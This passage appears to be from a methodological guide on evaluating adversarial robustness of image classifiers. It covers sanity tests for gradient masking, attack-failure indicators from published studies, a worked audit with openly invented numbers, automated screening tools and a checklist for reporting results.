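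The attack should be tuned equally hard against both defences, though the best settings may differ. For each network, the tester tries the same range of step sizes and losses, with at least ten random starting points, and keeps the result that is worst for the defence on each image. Carlini and colleagues advise using both targeted and untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack often works by lowering the correct class's score and a targeted one by raising another class's score, and either can succeed where the other gets stuck.

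### Five sanity tests

The following tests check the attack, not the defence. If an attack fails one, its robust accuracy figure is probably too high.

**Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones.** An iterative attack can take the single step and then improve on it. If PGD does worse than FGSM, the tester can plot the loss at each step for one image. If the loss jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help.

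**A larger budget should never help the defender**, because every change allowed at ε = 0.1 is also allowed at ε = 0.2. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers for voting ballots, reports a violation on one network, where APGD's results did not move steadily in one direction as ε grew. On two others, the gradients were exactly zero. The networks were often so confident that their outputs were exactly 1 and 0, and the researchers traced the problem to rounding in the software and hardware. A modified DLR loss overcame it.

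**An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on every image, because it can change the image into one from another class.** If it fails, the search is stuck, and the same problem may affect the results at small limits.

**White-box attacks should succeed more often than black-box ones**, because a white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking, image by image, that very few images withstand the gradient-based attack but are misclassified under the gradient-free one. Randomised defences often defeat gradient-free attacks too, so passing this test means less for them.

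**Doubling the number of attack iterations should barely change the result.** Few real attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so the result should not depend on where the tester stopped. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

A defence can pass such tests even when its score comes from masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network. Its developers had reported that it showed none of five common warning signs, which include failing the first four tests above. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, one version raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient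 over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

A stricter test, described in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), replaces a network's final layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. A sound attack should then succeed on every image. The attack originally used to evaluate one defence succeeded on only 4%. After the testers properly froze some layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, it succeeded on 100%. Some weak attacks still pass, so passing this test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound either.

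*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the same test to a defence that combines predictions from several noisy, resized copies of an image. The original attack succeeded on only 60% of the modified problems. The paper's own attacks then lowered the defence's accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 test images from 62% to 11% at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

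### Diagnosing a failed attack

The sanity tests can show that an attack is failing, but often not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) lists six causes, each with an automatic warning sign and a remedy:

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Use BPDA, or attack the logits |
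| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image found |
| Attack stops too early | The best loss is still improving by 1% or more of its total range over the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
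| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | An attack with no budget fails | Change the loss |

The tester checks for the first two failures on a few images before running the full attack, because either one would make the run pointless. The next three checks use records of the attack. If the attack still fails and none of these checks explains why, the tester removes the limit on perturbation size.

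Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model, so it could discard a successful attack.

They used the indicators to repair the tests of seven defences, using 100 test images for each. They tested distillation on MNIST and tested the CIFAR models at 8/255. The APGD column gives the lower accuracy from two runs, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss.

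| Defence | Failures in the original test | Original | APGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No gradient, stuck | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy, discarded successes, too early, stuck | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy, discarded successes, too early | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too early, stuck | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| "Turning a weakness into a strength" (detector) | Too early, wrong model, stuck | 77% | 3% | 1% |
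| JPEG compression with a misleading output layer | No gradient, wrong model | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (detector) | Too early, stuck | 75% | 2% | 3% |

No indicator gave a warning for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one with 48% accuracy. For k-winners-take-all, two warnings remained after the repairs. They were justified, because Tramèr and his co-authors had already reduced that defence's accuracy to less than 1% by averaging over many more random points.

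Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose tests others had already shown to be wrong, so the table doesn't show how often the indicators would miss a new kind of failure. The indicators can also raise false alarms. On six further published models, APGD with no limit on perturbation size failed on two to ten of ten images, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion is too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255.

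### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. Defences A and B use the same architecture and training data, and a tester attacks both on the same 1,000 images. The budgets are the usual ones, and SVHN uses the same values as CIFAR-10. PGD takes ten steps, and the L2 attack, DDN, takes 1,000.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 98.8% | 95.9% | 91.7% | 80.4% |
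| | B | 98.9% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | A | 84.1% | 56.3% | 49.7% | 59.8% |
| | B | 83.2% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 58.1% |
| SVHN | A | 91.5% | 60.8% | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| | B | 92.3% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 55.9% |

Three of B's scores are wrong, so its lead under PGD on all three datasets is not enough for a paper to call it the more robust defence.

The table shows an error on CIFAR-10, where B has 73.6% accuracy under PGD and 54.9% under FGSM, so the iterative attack is weaker than the single-step one. The tester saves the altered images and finds that PGD never changed a pixel by more than 2/255. B's network takes inputs standardised using a standard deviation of 0.25, and the PGD code applied the 8/255 budget to those inputs instead of the original pixels. With the correct budget, B's accuracy under PGD is 47.8%. Raising the budget would not have exposed this mistake, because accuracy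 would still have fallen steadily towards zero.

On SVHN, PGD beats FGSM as it should, but doubling the steps reveals a problem:

| PGD steps | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.0% | 51.7% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| B | 55.1% | 47.2% | 43.0% | 41.5% | 41.3% |

Ten attack steps were nearly enough for A but far too few for B, so using the same number for both favoured B. With enough steps, B ends up 10 points behind A.

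The MNIST fault appears only when the tester adds a black-box attack. Doubling DDN's steps changes nothing, but the Boundary Attack cuts B's L2 accuracy from 86.3% to 25.2%. If an image counts as correct only when it withstands both attacks, B's accuracy is 24.0% and A's is 79.6%. B has probably learned thresholds that hide the useful gradients, as L∞-trained MNIST networks often do.

After these corrections, A is clearly ahead under PGD on SVHN and under L2 on MNIST. The other gaps under PGD and L2 are less than 2 points, and the tester would have to count the images on which only one defence is correct before calling either defence better.

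The tester's own attack can also contain errors. In the first version of their study, Zhang and colleagues ran an attack in several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. The defence's developer found the mistake. The corrected attack saves the final images to disk, and a separate script tests them against the original defence. The same script can measure each perturbation, as in the CIFAR-10 example.

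### Tools that automate the checks

Some checks now run automatically. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness or zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if its accuracy is lower under the gradient-free Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source program that screens a model for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks. The program measures the average length of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise, and it reports masking if at least two of these exceed set limits. The full screening detected masking in 92% of tests on 12 setups known to have it. However, Talluri chose the limit for gradient length to reach that rate on the same 12 setups, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the screening works on new defences.

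Talluri also screened ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and flagged the two least robust, whose gradients were longest. One was Wong and colleagues' fast-trained network. AutoAttack had lowered its reported accuracy by only about 3 points, about as much as for Mądry and colleagues' network, so this flag may be a false alarm. Defensive distillation would also look safe by gradient length because it makes gradients vanish, so only the other two signals could reveal the problem.

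A second index predicts robustness without running an attack, by comparing distances between and within classes in the network's last hidden layer. It ranked 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack, and the three pairs it reversed differ by about half a point or less. It is therefore useful for sorting many models quickly but not for deciding between two close ones.

Auto-ART also tests several norms. Across the ten models, accuracy under the worst norm averaged 23.5 points below accuracy under L∞ alone. The models had been trained for L∞, and the drop depends on the budgets chosen for the other norms. All these tests used CIFAR-10, so the limits may need adjusting for MNIST and SVHN.

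None of these checks produces an adaptive attack, and Pintor and colleagues describe designing one as hard to automate. Language model agents may eventually do this, and AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures their progress.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks with default settings. A results table, with its caption or notes, should state:

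- the dataset, the number of test images and how the tester chose them
- the architecture, training data, stopping rule and number of training runs
- the attacker's goal and knowledge, the norm, the budget and the pixel scale
- clean accuracy on the same images, for the defended network and a matching undefended one
- robust accuracy as a share of all test images, taking the worst result for each image
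- each attack's code version, loss, steps, step size and restarts, and the number of random draws if the defence is randomised
- accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough to bring it down to chance
- the results of the sanity tests, including any that failed
- the margin of error and the variation between training runs
- where to find the code, the trained networks and the saved adversarial images
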